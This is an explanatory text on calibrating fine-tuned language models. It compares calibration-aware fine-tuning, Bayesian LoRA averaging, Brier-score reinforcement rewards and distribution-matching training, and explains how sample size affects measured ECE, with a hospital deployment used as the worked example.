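In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) start with models that preference training has made overconfident. They argue that this training teaches a model to favor one answer too strongly, and that the model then does the same on multiple-choice questions. Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and other subjects. The table compares the ECE after this fine-tuning with the ECE after temperature scaling, on new questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge, which wasn't in the training data.

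| Model | Same datasets: before | Temperature | Fine-tuned again | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature | Fine-tuned again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

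On the training datasets, fine-tuning improved calibration more than temperature scaling did for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, it was clearly better for two models, about equal for Llama and slightly worse for Vicuna. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy, which temperature scaling can't do. Llama's accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.1% on the training datasets and from 78.1% to 80.0% on ARC-Challenge.

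Despite its name, this version of the method is ordinary SFT. Adding a calibration-error term to the loss made little difference. The same kind of training left models overconfident in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so the result must depend on the starting model and the questions. Here the starting models were badly overconfident and got more than a third of the questions wrong. Training on the ones they got wrong would lower their confidence.

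Xiao and colleagues also tested a version that trains on the text of the questions as well as the answers. It raised the Llama model's accuracy on the training datasets to 83.4%, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge was no higher than with the first version, so much of the gain seems specific to those datasets. This version does need a calibration term, which groups questions by the model's confidence and pushes the confidence in each group toward the group's accuracy. The ECE was 0.090. When they trained on the calibration term alone, the model guessed at random, with an accuracy of 25% and an ECE near zero.

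### Averaging over several versions

After fine-tuning on a small dataset, many different settings of the LoRA matrices may fit the examples about equally well. Bayesian versions of LoRA estimate this range of settings and average their predictions. If three plausible settings give an answer probabilities of 0.98, 0.75 and 0.40, the averaged probability is 0.71. The settings should disagree more on questions unlike the training data, so the average should be less confident there.

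Wang and colleagues list Bayesian LoRA among existing calibration methods, but they compared CogCalib with two simpler kinds of averaging: averaging three separately fine-tuned models, and averaging four runs of a single model with random parts of the network switched off. With only 580 WinoGrande training examples, averaging three models lowered ECE from 20.5% to 14.8%, and averaging four runs lowered it to 17.8%. On the psychology questions in the earlier table, which were a new domain, the two methods lowered ECE from 23.4% to 18.8% and 20.4%, respectively. Most of the error remained in both tests, and each answer took three or four times as much computation.

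### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence q, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 points for stating 0.70 and 0.30 for stating 1.00. When q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so a model still gets a higher reward by being right more often.

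The method needs training questions whose answers a program can check, and its benefit carried over only partly to other datasets. It trains the percentage the model states, so it doesn't guarantee that the probabilities of the answer tokens are calibrated.

### Matching a requested distribution

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues showed in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (May 2026) that fine-tuning can teach a model to produce random outputs with requested probabilities. They trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on prompts asking for a random number from a stated distribution. In one version of the training, a program calculates the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the valid outputs are 10, 11 and 20, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each digit is a token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.8, and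 a 0 should follow that 1 with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

The other version uses ordinary SFT on numbers sampled from the distribution, with many different samples for each prompt. It worked about as well, as expected from the gradient rule when the same context has varied continuations. However, it took roughly ten times as many updates.

On 12 kinds of distribution that the models hadn't been trained on, the typical error fell to between a quarter and a half of what it had been. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, but some became worse at arithmetic.

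Baldelli and colleagues call this calibration, but it is different from having confidence that matches how often answers are right. If a user asks for a fair die roll, the model should give each number a probability of 1/6, and no number is wrong. If a user asks for someone's birthday, only one date is right, and the probability the model gives a date should match how likely that date is to be correct. A model could simulate die rolls perfectly and still be 99% confident in a false birthday. The experiment shows that fine-tuning doesn't have to make a distribution too narrow, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning can make a model's confidence in facts reliable.

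### Checking a fine-tuned model

Checking calibration after fine-tuning requires questions that have known answers and don't appear in the training data. A hospital fine-tuning a model, for example, should collect new medical questions, questions on other subjects its staff will ask about, such as employment law, and general questions of a kind the model could answer before. It should measure accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC separately for each group, because overconfidence in one group can cancel out underconfidence in another when the groups are combined. KL divergence from the starting model on the same prompts would show where the model has drifted, but not whether the drift did harm.

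The comparison should use the same questions, source of confidence and prompt before and after training. If a base model needs a few solved examples in the prompt to answer in the right format, the fine-tuned model should get them too. It is also worth testing the fine-tuned model with the prompt that the staff will use.

The developer should repeat these measurements after each pass over the training data and compare versions by their loss on held-out questions as well as by accuracy, because accuracy alone doesn't reveal growing overconfidence. If the chosen version is still overconfident, the developer can fit a temperature on some of the held-out questions and test it on the rest.

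The number of questions matters because an accuracy measured on few answers is noisy. For a group of n answers,

standard error of accuracy = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

In a group of 100 answers with an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.80 × 0.20/100), or 0.04. Since ECE counts errors in either direction as positive, this noise makes it too high on average. The average size of a random error is about 0.8 times its standard error, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 0.03 between confidence and accuracy in this group.

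The next table applies this to a calibrated model whose answers are spread evenly over ten groups. For simplicity, every group has an accuracy of 80%.

| Total answers | Answers per group | Standard error per group | Measured ECE when the true value is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.089 | about 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.040 | about 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 0.020 | about 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | about 0.01 |

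A thousand answers are therefore enough to detect an ECE of 0.15 but not to distinguish 0.02 from 0.03. Halving the noise takes four times as many answers, and doubling the number of groups without increasing the noise takes twice as many. Dong and colleagues prove the same relationship for their estimates, where the number of examples needed grows with B/ε² for B groups and an error of ε.

In practice, an overconfident model puts most of its answers in the top group, which makes the estimate less noisy. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, and an accuracy of 85% on all of them has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. So CogCalib's improvement from 11.2% to 2.5% is much too large to be noise, but the difference between 2.5% and the 3.7% from its third penalty could be noise.

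Fitting one temperature takes fewer marked answers than measuring a small ECE. In the hospital example, 400 medical questions would give an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of 2 points. The fitted temperature would be 2.3 at 78% accuracy and 1.9 at 82%, one standard error either side. With 14 questions, as in the smallest test of Laya, the standard error is 11 points, and the temperatures one standard error either side are 3.6 and 1.3.

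If the hospital can get only 200 legal questions, it can compare average confidence with overall accuracy instead of calculating ECE over ten groups. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 3.5 points, small enough to detect overconfidence of 20 points. Until it has marked 200 answers, it could use the ratio of the base model's probability to the fine-tuned model's to find unfamiliar questions, and have a person check the answers to those.
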